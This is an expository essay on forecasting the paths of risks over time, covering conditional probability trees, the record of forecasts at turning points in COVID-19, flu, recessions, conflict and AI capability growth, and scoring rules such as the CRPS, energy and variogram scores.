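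A tree can represent any sequence of rises and falls in a danger if each question covers the same danger at a later date. Forecasters estimate how likely the danger is to be high in 2027, then how likely it is to be high in 2028 given each possible answer for 2027, and so on. But n yes-or-no questions produce 2ⁿ branches. Ten questions produce 1,024, and McCaslin and colleagues considered even the 16 branches from four questions too much work for their experts.

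Forecasters usually keep the tree manageable by assuming that the chance of a dangerous year depends only on whether the previous year was dangerous. A ten-year forecast then requires 19 probabilities, one for the first year and two for each of the other nine. If the chances of moving between calm and danger stay the same from year to year, three probabilities are enough.

The small tree already relies on this assumption, because its hazard from 2031 depends on the rules but not on whether there was an incident. That may be wrong, because an incident could be a sign that the technology is more dangerous than people thought. If both hazards were twice as high after an incident, at 0.4% and 2%, the expected hazard would be higher after an incident (1.04%) than without one (0.84%).

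This assumption loses cycles, just as asking an expert only about neighbouring years does. Suppose four dangerous years always alternate with four calm ones. In a randomly chosen year, there is a 75% chance that the next year will be of the same kind. A forecaster who supplies only that 75% gets quite different paths:

| Event | Actual cycle | Only the present state matters |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous period ends after one year | 0% | 25% |
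| A dangerous period lasts more than four years | 0% | 32% |
| Four years after a dangerous year, it is dangerous again | 0% | 53% |

Adding some history to the state fixes this. With eight states, one for each year of the cycle, the tree reproduces the cycle exactly. But someone has to suspect a cycle and have an idea of its length before choosing those states.

Modeling spikes requires less memory of earlier months. If each calm month has a 3% chance of being followed by a spike, and each spike month has a 60% chance of being the last, the simulated paths contain a spike about every three years, lasting 1.7 months on average. The questions have to be frequent enough to detect these spikes. A check each December would miss a spike in March, while a question about "any month this year" would detect the spike but couldn't distinguish one bad month from twelve. Yes-or-no questions also leave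 out how high the risk rises during a spike.

### Conditional pairs and unscored branches

Metaculus lets forecasters build the smallest possible tree, which its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes. They forecast a "child" question twice, once assuming that a "parent" question resolves "yes" and once assuming "no". In the paper's example, the crowd gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. Even if Bing had a 50% chance of reaching 5%, learning whether it did would remove only about 1% of the uncertainty about whether Alphabet would fall below $1 trillion.

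Metaculus later allowed the answer to the child question to be a number or a date, with a full probability distribution on each branch. Forecasters could then predict when a danger would peak, or how high, with and without strict rules. The parent question still has to be yes-or-no, so making one year's value depend on an earlier year's, as in the survey of Italian demographers, means dividing the earlier year's possible values into ranges.

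Metaculus scores only the branch that happens. If there is an incident by 2028, it scores the 60% forecast for rules after an incident but never the 20% forecast for rules without one. Nobody can then check whether the incident made rules 40 points more likely. A full tree with ten yearly questions has 1,023 probabilities, and only ten of them would receive a score.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on every branch that might happen, but forecasters have little reason to work hard on an unlikely branch. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this problem in markets on whether scientific findings would hold up, where researchers could afford to repeat only a few of the studies. Its solution is to choose the studies at random and scale up the payoffs. If a study has a 5% chance of being chosen, the market multiplies its payoffs by 20, so careful forecasting of that study earns as much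 on average as if it were certain to be chosen.

This works only if someone controls which branch happens, and nobody can decide at random whether an AI incident occurs. A government could in principle choose between policies at random, but it would sometimes have to pick one that the forecasters expected to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out this problem and proposes asking instead about a related quantity that people can observe whichever policy the government chooses.

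### A link between events is not always an effect

The small tree has a hazard of 0.2% with strict rules and 1% without them, but the rules may not cause the difference. Careful societies might adopt strict rules and also build safer AI, while careless ones do neither. If the rules themselves had no effect, forcing them on a careless society would leave its hazard at 1%. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal.

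The blogger Dynomight makes this argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, about the idea of using conditional prediction markets to make decisions ("futarchy"). Suppose traders expect a higher risk of nuclear war if the US president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Part of the increase may come from what the decision would reveal about the president's mood and what he might do next, but only the risk added by the no-fly zone itself is a reason not to declare one.

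The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* that traders can take causes into account, and that the problem arises when decision-makers know something the market doesn't. He proposes announcing when the decision will be made and letting insiders trade beforehand, so that the decision reveals nothing new. That could work for a vote next month, but it helps much less with a tree in which the rules might come in 2030, because today's forecasters can't know what a future government will know, and adopting the rules would reveal some of it.

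The same ambiguity affects how people interpret disasters. The experts in the 2024 study thought extinction would be more likely if AI deprived many people of basic freedoms. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why such a warning wouldn't reduce the risk by prompting governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in a related study with many of the same people, the worried group thought extinction would be less likely after a series of increasingly harmful AI incidents, mostly because they expected society to respond.

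Forecasters who only want to predict the path can combine both effects in one number. A government deciding whether to adopt the rules needs a different question, such as what the hazard would be if a coin toss decided whether the rules passed. Adoption would then not be evidence of how careful the society already was.

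## How often do forecasts catch turning points and sudden spikes?

The first questions in the AI extinction tree won't be settled until 2030, but epidemiologists, economists and conflict researchers can already compare many forecasts with what happened. Those forecasts have been least accurate during sudden spikes and at turning points, the dates when a path changes direction.

Forecasters can miss a turning point because nothing known at the time pointed to it. They can also have evidence of a turn but revise their forecasts too little, which economists call smoothing. The forecast's format or the model behind it may also give them no way to express a turn. Better questions can fix the format and might reduce smoothing, but they can't help when the evidence is missing.

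### COVID-19 cases in quiet weeks and fast ones

The largest record comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government bodies. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of its forecasts of reported cases. Teams gave seven percentiles for each week, one to four weeks ahead.

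While cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the teams' 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes. The Hub's ensemble, which took the median of all the teams' percentiles, was generally among the most reliable forecasts, but in November 2020 its ranges for the states contained fewer than half of the outcomes even one week ahead. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the reported number of cases was outside the 95% range for most places at every lead time.

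Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to label each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or trough. The ranges held up best in troughs. Accuracy was worst when cases were rising, followed by when they were falling, and teams generally forecast too few cases on the way up and too many on the way down. Confident forecasts of further growth were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks. (The labels rely on hindsight. A week counts as a peak only because growth then stopped, so anyone who projects recent growth forward will look bad there.)

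The teams were also compared with a simple baseline that repeated last week's count, with a range based on past changes. Only seven of 22 teams beat it for the states. The baseline can never forecast a turn, but it beat most teams during rises and falls because its ranges were wider. If cases rise from 1,000 to 1,500, a team that forecast 1,100 to 1,300 gets the direction right but misses the outcome, while a baseline range of 400 to 1,600 contains it.

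Missing information explains part of this. Most teams beat the baseline when they forecast deaths in much the same format, probably because reported cases give advance notice of deaths. No equally clear signal precedes cases. But a forecaster who lacks information can still give a wide range, and most teams didn't. LNQ-ens1 did. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights that its makers chose by hand each week. Its 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases close to 95% of the time in all four phases, but it stopped forecasting in June 2021, so it was never tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

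Some models' assumptions also limited the turning points they could predict. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues examined assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. A model that holds behaviour fixed can produce a peak when too few people are left to infect, but it can't produce an earlier peak caused by frightened people staying at home.

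### Flu has a season

A flu forecaster knows in the summer that there will almost certainly be a wave that winter. The forecaster doesn't know which week it will peak, how high the peak will be, or how fast the wave will rise and fall. With COVID-19, forecasters often didn't know whether another wave was coming.

FluSight, the CDC's flu forecasting contest, now asks for weekly hospital admissions. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained these shares of outcomes:

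| Season | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 90% | 84% |
| 2022–23 | 86% | 78% |

These figures are too low, but not disastrous. They average over quiet and busy weeks, though, and the ranges did worse between October 2022 and January 2023, when admissions rose sharply and then peaked. In that period, only one model's 95% ranges contained more than 80% of outcomes. That model relied on human judgement, which is encouraging for people who draw or adjust curves, but the result comes from part of one season, and the model submitted too few forecasts to enter the full comparison.

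People who drew curves for Epicast also did better on flu than on chikungunya, which was new to the Americas. Experience of past seasons helps even when the exact timing of the next one is uncertain, but it helps less when conditions differ from the past. The FluSight evaluation suggests that a lack of comparable data on hospital admissions may be one reason the forecast ranges were too narrow.

### Five recessions out of 153

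Recessions don't arrive on a schedule, even though economists talk about a business cycle. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) checked forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a recession when a country's output fell over a year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. The table shows how often the average private-sector growth forecast was negative.

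| Date of the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly, forecasting six recessions in April of the year before. In a broader count reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), which includes tiny economies such as Nauru, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year they happened. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, dating recessions more precisely with quarterly data doesn't change the result, and the recessions of 2011–12 largely surprised forecasters even though the financial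 crisis was recent.

The number of recessions a forecaster catches means little without the number of false alarms. Someone who predicted a recession for every country every year would have caught all 153 recessions and been wrong 1,153 times. The forecasters in the study did the opposite and rarely predicted a recession that didn't come.

Forecasting growth as a single number makes the record look somewhat worse than it is. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. The average is growth of 1.2%, so if a recession followed, the study would count it as missed, even though the forecaster thought one was more than twice as likely as usual. Asking for the probability of a recession would have revealed the 30% chance.

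The earliest forecasts, though, contained hardly any warning that a better format could have revealed. In April of the year before a recession, forecasters predicted almost the same growth as they did for ordinary years. They would have predicted less if they had seen extra danger. Their forecasts began to drop below those for ordinary years only around the middle of that year, and a better format might have helped from that autumn onwards.

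### Did forecasters smooth the path?

Forecasters who have used all the available evidence should be as likely to raise their next forecast as to lower it. If one cut is usually followed by another, the earlier forecast was too high given what forecasters already knew. Economists can therefore look for smoothing (revising forecasts too gradually) without knowing what information forecasters had.

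An and colleagues found considerable inertia in forecast revisions in ordinary years as well as recession years. When a recession approached, forecasters revised faster but still not fast enough. They cut their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 recession cases between April and October of the year before, and in 147 between October and the following April. The ordinary years provide stronger evidence of inertia, because the study selected the recession years for their poor growth, so most revisions in those cases were bound to be downwards.

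Some of the apparent smoothing may come from averaging. For example, ten forecasters might all expect growth of 3%. If two more of them notice trouble each month and immediately switch to forecasting a fall of 2%, the average drops by one point a month for five months, even though no individual forecaster has smoothed anything. In that case, the remedy is to publish the individual forecasts, because a growing split between 3% and −2% is itself a warning.

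An and colleagues found that forecasters also missed booms, defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average. In December of the boom year itself, forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Fear of announcing bad news can't explain that. Models that always predict a return to normal growth could, and so could a reluctance to accept surprising news, good or bad, but the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

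### Wars that start from zero

The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), a research project that forecasts armed conflict, invited teams to predict monthly deaths in wars involving a government. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that 87% of the monthly figures for countries are zero, as are 99% of those for squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East. A few of the remaining figures are very large.

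The best single guess for a peaceful country is zero deaths, which is nearly always right but gives no warning of a war. An average is hardly better, because a place with a 1% chance of 120 deaths has the same average, 1.2, as a place where one or two people die every month. In an earlier VIEWS contest to forecast changes in deaths, even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places. On common measures, most entries did worse than a forecast of no change.

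In the new challenge, thirteen teams forecast death tolls for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They could submit up to 1,000 possible tolls for each month, which let them include a small chance of a disaster. Hegre and colleagues published their plan and descriptions of the entries before most of the outcomes were known, so that nobody could adjust a method afterwards.

Some of the entries can't predict an outbreak because they base a country's forecast on its own recent death tolls, a limitation noted in their descriptions. One of the organisers' benchmarks uses the death tolls from the last twelve months, so after a year of peace it gives peace a probability of 100%. Such a method may still score well, because most peaceful countries stay peaceful.

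Another entry searches historical data for sequences of deaths similar in shape to the recent one, and forecasts the average of what followed them. This method can pick up build-ups that often lead to war, but averaging flattens rare spikes, as it did with the simulated outbreaks.

David Randahl and Johan Vegelius describe a more promising structure in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024). Their model moves each country between a few conflict states from month to month, then draws a death toll that fits the state. This is the calm-and-danger tree from the last section with numbers attached. If a peaceful country has a 1% chance each month of sliding into war, the most likely toll in each of the next twelve months is zero, but about one in nine twelve-month paths includes a war. The model can therefore represent a possible outbreak,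 though it still needs evidence about which countries are at risk. The challenge won't fully test these paths, because its main score treats each month separately.

### When a rising line gets steeper

A path can also change speed without changing direction. In November 2026, the AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal company data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

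The public evidence is an index that combines results from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

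Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year. Someone who extended that line in October 2025 would have forecast another 10 points by October 2026, but the actual gain would have been about 19. The forecast would still have counted as correct if it were checked only for direction.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, recorded a numerical forecast of its "time horizon" for software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the best model completes about half the time. It was then about five hours, and she describes the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Over the long run, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months, while *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. The first and third rows below extend those two trends over the thirteen months from the release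 of the five-hour model to the end of 2026.

| Basis | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 hours |
| Cotra's forecast in January | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 66 hours |
| Cotra's guess after the February model | over 100 hours |

The range in brackets runs from Cotra's 20th to her 80th percentile. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and after only a month she decided that her forecast was much too low. METR's original report had already noted that doubling might have sped up, though on just six data points, and Cotra had raised her median a little because of it. She still gave this early sign little weight, since her 80th percentile of 40 hours implies that she gave the faster trend no more than about a one-in-five chance of lasting the year. It may never be clear how far off she was. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities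 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR report, warns that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Other specialists were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that six weeks before METR's report, an Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The *AI 2027* forecasters called the acceleration "very unexpected". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that it puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of their scenario, though early in the year they had found progress running behind it.

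### Could anyone have seen the change coming?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked their predictions against later data. On three of four measures of AI ability, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The best fit used one line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and another for the rest. The reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. But nobody could have drawn that line before the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so the test shows that progress sped up without showing that a forecaster could have known when it would.

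The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps for the same reason. If so, Anthropic's speedup may have been easier to predict, because forecasters could have already seen a similar change at OpenAI. METR instead guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI doing research, although other factors probably helped to start it. Its reasons for that guess are redacted.

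If Anthropic has caught up with a change that OpenAI had already made, its progress may continue along the new, steeper line, but if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the line may keep getting steeper. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the second possibility seriously enough to warn that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

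There was also a third reading before METR published. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. In the example with 10 points a year, a single jump would mean a gain of 10 points over the next twelve months, while a steeper line would mean a gain of 19. Anthropic's unreleased models fit the steeper line, but lack of access to them, rather than smoothing, kept outside forecasters from seeing this.

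### Which methods have faced a spike?

Much of the evidence on spikes and turning points concerns the simplest kinds of forecast. Several of the methods that seem best suited to describing these changes have hardly been tested on them.

| Method | Record on spikes and turning points |
|---|---|
| One figure for each year | Long, for recessions |
| A range for each date | Long, for COVID-19 and flu |
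| Hand-drawn curves | Two flu seasons and one chikungunya epidemic |
| Models that switch between calm and violent states | Entered in the VIEWS challenge |
| Questions about how one date depends on another | Apparently none; the main tests were on population, which changes slowly |
| Scenarios | Single cases, such as Shell's |
| Conditional trees about AI | None until 2030 |

There also seems to be no study in which people forecast several complete paths for a series with sudden spikes, with a probability for each, and those paths are compared with what happened.

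A model's average score on a spiky series may not show how well it predicts the spikes. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*, trained a model on simulated outbreaks and tested it on 17 diseases. Its average errors were smaller than its rivals', but quiet weeks can dominate an average. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* reports ranges for US COVID-19 that contained about the right share of outcomes overall. But if four-fifths of weeks are quiet, ranges that contain the outcome in 99% of quiet weeks can miss it in 21% of fast-changing weeks and still contain it in 95% of weeks overall.

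## How should a forecast of a whole path be scored?

A tournament could help fill the gap in the evidence by asking people and models to forecast whole paths of the same series and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Its organisers would need a score that rewards forecasters for submitting a set of possible paths that reflects what they believe. Most contests score each date separately and add up the results, which gives forecasters no credit for knowing how one date depends on another.

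### Scoring one date at a time

The usual score for a numerical forecast of one date is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here y is the value that occurred, X and X′ are two values drawn independently from the forecast, and E is the average over all draws. The first term is the forecast's average error. The second subtracts half the average gap between two draws, so that forecasters don't score worse for reporting uncertainty they really have. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast of a single number the CRPS is the size of the error. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that the CRPS also equals the Brier score added up over every possible threshold.

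Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1 above its average in the first year and 1 below in the second, or the reverse. Forecaster P predicts exactly this. Forecaster Q thinks the two years are independent, and forecaster R thinks both will be high or both will be low.

All three give each year a 50% chance of a 1 and a 50% chance of a −1. Whichever value occurs, a draw from the forecast is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so the average error is 1. Two draws also differ by 1 on average. The CRPS is the average error minus half the average difference between draws, so all three score 1 − ½ = 0.5 in each year. R, who considers the swing impossible, gets the same score as P. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that every score that works date by date has this limitation.

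### Comparing whole paths

The energy score uses the same formula but replaces values with paths:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Now y is the whole observed path, X and X′ are two paths drawn independently from the forecast, and the double bars mean straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at each date. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* classes the energy score as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the forecast they believe.

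If the observed path is (1, −1), half of P's draws match it and the other half are (−1, 1), which is √8 ≈ 2.83 away, so the average distance is 1.41. Two of P's own draws are also 1.41 apart on average. Subtracting half of that gives P a score of 1.41 − 0.71 ≈ 0.71. Both of R's paths are 2 away from the observed one, so R's score is 2 − 0.71 ≈ 1.29.

The variogram score looks only at the gaps between dates:

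variogram score = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)².

The sum runs over all pairs of dates i and j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight the organiser gives to each pair. Some versions count every pair twice, which doubles the scores without changing the ranking. The power p, usually 0.5 or 1, controls how much large gaps count. With p and the weight both set to 1, the observed gap between the two years is 2. The expected gap is 2 under P, 1 under Q and 0 under R, so the squared errors are 0, 1 and 4.

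| Forecast | Possible paths | CRPS in each year | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: the years swing | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Q: independent years | all four combinations | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |
| R: the years move together | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.29 | 4 |

The variogram score separates the three most clearly, but it doesn't change if every value in a forecast shifts by the same amount. A forecast of (101, 99) or (99, 101) also scores 0, although every value is about 100 too high. So does a forecast that gives (1, −1) with certainty, which will be wrong half the time. The variogram score is proper, since no forecast scores better on average than the honest one, but many bad forecasts can score equally well. It therefore needs to be used alongside a score that depends on the levels.

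### Long paths dilute the difference

The energy score separates these forecasts less well as paths get longer. If a 100-year path consists of fifty of these swings, each with an independent direction, the energy scores are 7.05 for P, 7.06 for Q and 7.09 for R. Q's score is now only 0.1% worse than P's, compared with 21% worse for a single swing. The distance between two paths adds up the gaps from all 100 years, and about half of the years differ whichever forecast a path comes from, so the total hardly depends on which years go together.

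With equal weights, the variogram score also separates P, Q and R only slightly. Only 50 of the 4,950 pairs of years belong to the same swing, so P scores 4,900, Q 4,950 and R 5,100. If the organiser counts only pairs of neighbouring years, the scores are 49, 99 and 249. The choice of weights therefore matters a lot, but choosing well requires some idea of which years depend on each other. Counting only neighbouring years would work poorly for an eight-year cycle, whose peaks and troughs are four years apart.

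Researchers disagree about how serious the energy score's weakness is. Pic and colleagues cite simulations by Pinson and Tastu in which it responded more to a wrong average than to wrong dependence, and worked less well as the number of variables grew. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, found that it detected errors comparably well, including errors in dependence. They argue that a small gap between two scores is good evidence if it recurs in every round, so the size of the gap is not informative by itself. They recommend the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average gap between two forecasters' scores with how much that gap varies from round to round.

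The 100-year example partly supports them. The gap between P's and Q's scores is the same whichever path the danger takes, so an exact calculation would rank P and Q correctly after one round. But forecasters usually submit a limited number of simulated paths. If P submits 100 random paths, sampling noise typically moves the score by about 0.1, which is eleven times the gap. Reducing that noise to the size of the gap would take more than 10,000 paths.

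### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. P gave the observed swing a probability of 1/2, so it scores 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Q gave it 1/4 and scores 1.39, while R gave it zero probability and receives an infinite penalty. Over fifty swings, P scores 34.7 and Q scores 69.3. With this score, a longer path makes the difference between them clearer.

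This works for yes-or-no paths, including conditional trees. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it, so the score for a ten-year tree is the sum of ten logarithms.

Forecasts of quantities such as inflation are harder to score, because any exact path of decimal numbers has a probability of zero. The score instead uses the forecast's density at the observed path, which is the probability per unit of volume around it. Some statistical models provide this density, for instance by giving a distribution for each month given the months before. A set of simulated or hand-drawn paths has to be smoothed into a density, which works badly for long paths. If a simulated path has a one-in-three chance of being close to the actual value in each of 12 months, independently, it has a one-in-531,441 chance of being close in all 12. A set of 1,000 such paths would almost never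 include one that was close throughout, so the score would depend mostly on how the organiser smoothed the set.

### Scoring the dependence by itself

Organisers might prefer to score the dependence between dates separately, so that a forecaster who predicts it well but misjudges the levels still gets credit. Statisticians isolate this dependence by replacing each value with its percentile in the distribution for that date. The joint distribution of these percentiles, called a copula, describes only how the values on different dates are related.

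Ziel and Berk's "marginal-copula score" multiplies the sum of the one-date scores by a score for the copula, such as the energy score of the percentiles. In their simulations, one version distinguished very strongly between correct and incorrect dependence. But the observed values must also be converted to percentiles, which requires the true distribution for each date, and nobody knows it. Using the forecaster's own distribution instead can reward mistakes. If the forecast ranges are much too wide, the actual values all land near the 50th percentile, and the flawed forecast can get a better copula score than the true distribution would. Ziel and Berk propose collecting the percentiles from many rounds and replacing them with their ranks, so that they spread evenly from 0 to 100.

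Fissler and Hoga (2024), in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?*, prove that no score can rank forecasts of dependence alone unless everyone uses the same, correct marginals. Suppose two yearly values are independent in each of two possible worlds, but both lie between 0 and 1 in the first world and between 100 and 101 in the second. Someone who doesn't know which world is real should expect both values to be low or both to be high, which is strong dependence. But the expected score of any forecast they make is the average of its expected scores in the two worlds. If "independent" gets the best expected score in each world, it also gets the best average, even though it is the wrong forecast for someone who doesn't know which world is real.

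Ziel and Berk present their product of scores as strictly proper, but a product of proper scores need not even be proper, although a sum of them is. Suppose two events always happen together or not at all. A forecaster who calls one certain and the other impossible always gets a Brier score of 0 on one of them, so the product is always 0, the best possible score.

Fissler and Hoga instead use a two-step test. It first compares the marginals, then compares the dependence only if the marginals are about equally accurate. In an application to stock markets, two standard models forecast each index equally well, but one was better at forecasting how the indices moved together.

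### How many observed paths each score needs

A proper score guarantees only that an honest forecast gets the best result on average. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) measured how often scores detect a flawed forecast from few observations. They simulated 19 kinds of error in sets of numbers that could represent the values at each date on a path. For each kind, they chose the size of the error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 observed sets, with a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows how often some other scores detected the same errors.

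| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every average is too high | 77% | 83% | 10% |
| Every spread is too narrow | 45% | 61% | 78% |
| It misses that all values move together | 8% | 25% | 24% |
| It misses that neighbours move in opposite directions | 8% | 27% | 28% |
| It leaves out one distinct group of outcomes | 9% | 10% | 8% |

These averages cover sets of different sizes and use the ensemble size that suited each score best. Even so, the energy and variogram scores missed about three-quarters of the errors in dependence that the logarithmic score was set to detect. A score that detects an error 25% of the time from 30 paths needs about 200 paths to reach 80%. The last row is worrying for forecasts of spikes, because a forecaster who leaves out the future with an epidemic makes this kind of error.

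The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's averages, variances and correlations, detected about half of the errors in the third and fourth rows. But the simulated data in those tests were normally distributed, which suits this score. It was no better than the other scores at detecting the missing group of outcomes.

Marcotte and colleagues also tested the scores on a more realistic case. They fitted a model to the output of solar power stations, treated it as the truth, and calculated how much profit an operator would lose by relying on flawed versions of it. Removing all dependence cost 2.3% of profit. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, but the CRPS did so no more often than chance. Adding a small constant to every value cost 5.1%. The CRPS always detected this error, the energy score 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%. Both errors were larger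 than those in the main tests, so the high detection rates are less impressive than they look, but the failures are still informative. Combining the CRPS and the variogram score would have caught both problems.

More recently, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, took the one-date forecasts of three general-purpose models on 14 tasks, including UK COVID-19 figures and economic series. They kept the same 100 values for each date and changed only how they joined the values into paths. Compared with joining them at random, letting high values tend to follow high values improved the variogram score across dates by 22% and the CRPS for the highest value in the whole forecast by 25%, but the energy score by less than 3%. A tournament that reported only the energy score would therefore make the improvement look minor. The dependence between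 dates came from a simple rule based on past persistence, and a fixed, high level of persistence achieved much of the improvement in the variogram score.

Using both scores can also help diagnose a model. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) is about simulating the distance between a driver and the car in front. It proposes fitting a model twice, once by the energy score and once by the variogram score. If the two fits give different settings, the model's assumption about how random errors carry over from moment to moment is probably wrong.

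*Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) proposes a new score for the paths in weather forecasts, based on a mathematical summary that records the order in which values change. The score is strictly proper if the values stay within fixed limits. The energy score is also strictly proper, so this property doesn't show that the new score would need fewer observed paths.

### Building a score from what matters

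Pic and colleagues offer a general way to design scores around a decision. The organiser turns every path into a simpler quantity, such as its total, its highest value or whether it stays above some level for three months, and then applies a proper score to that quantity. The result is a proper score for paths, and so is any weighted sum of such scores with no negative weights.

A hospital that fears a long run of high admissions can apply the Brier score to the share of forecast paths that contain one. Someone who must buy a year's supply of vaccine can apply the CRPS to the annual total. Neither score checks the whole forecast, but a good result is easy to understand.

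The variogram score fits this framework because it is a sum of squared errors for the size of the change between dates. Another weakness is that, with p at 1, it checks only the average size of the change. In the two-year example, the change is always exactly 2. A forecaster who gives equal probability to the danger staying level or jumping by 4 predicts an average change of 2, and so also gets a perfect score. Applying the CRPS to the size of the change fixes this, giving 0 to P and 1 to this forecaster. That version is probably better for a danger with occasional spikes, because it distinguishes frequent small changes from rare large ones.

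The organiser has to choose which quantities to score and how to weight them before the outcome is known. If a tournament scores only the series in which a crisis occurs, forecasters do best by predicting a crisis everywhere.

### One path is about one observation

A monthly forecast for ten years can be checked against 120 values, but the values depend on each other, so they contain much less information than 120 independent tests. If the gap between two forecasters' monthly scores has a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, the average gap over ten years is about as reliable as an average of seven independent months. A forecaster who is ahead only because a single early shock went the right way may stay ahead in every later month for the same reason.

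One path may provide only one observation of how outcomes on different dates are related. Seeing (1, −1) rules out R, but it favours P over Q by only two to one, because P gave that path a probability of 1/2 and Q gave it 1/4. Five separate two-year paths, all of them swings, would favour P over Q by 32 to one.

Treating related questions as independent can lead to unfair verdicts on forecasters. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) examines a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. The usual calculation assumes that the questions are independent. In simulations with 30 related questions, this calculation rejected 27.8% of perfectly calibrated experts, when about 5% should have failed. Correcting for the dependence removes the false rejections but can't restore the missing information.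 Even with a perfect correction, the chance of catching an expert with a moderate bias was 26.0%, compared with 53.8% for independent questions.

Adding more places doesn't always help. Fifty US states in the same COVID-19 wave share the same variant and many of the same surprises, so they count for far fewer than fifty independent observations. When forecasts for the next year are issued every month, consecutive forecasts overlap by eleven months. Ziel and Berk consider non-overlapping forecast periods statistically preferable, though they aren't always practical.

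### A recipe for a tournament

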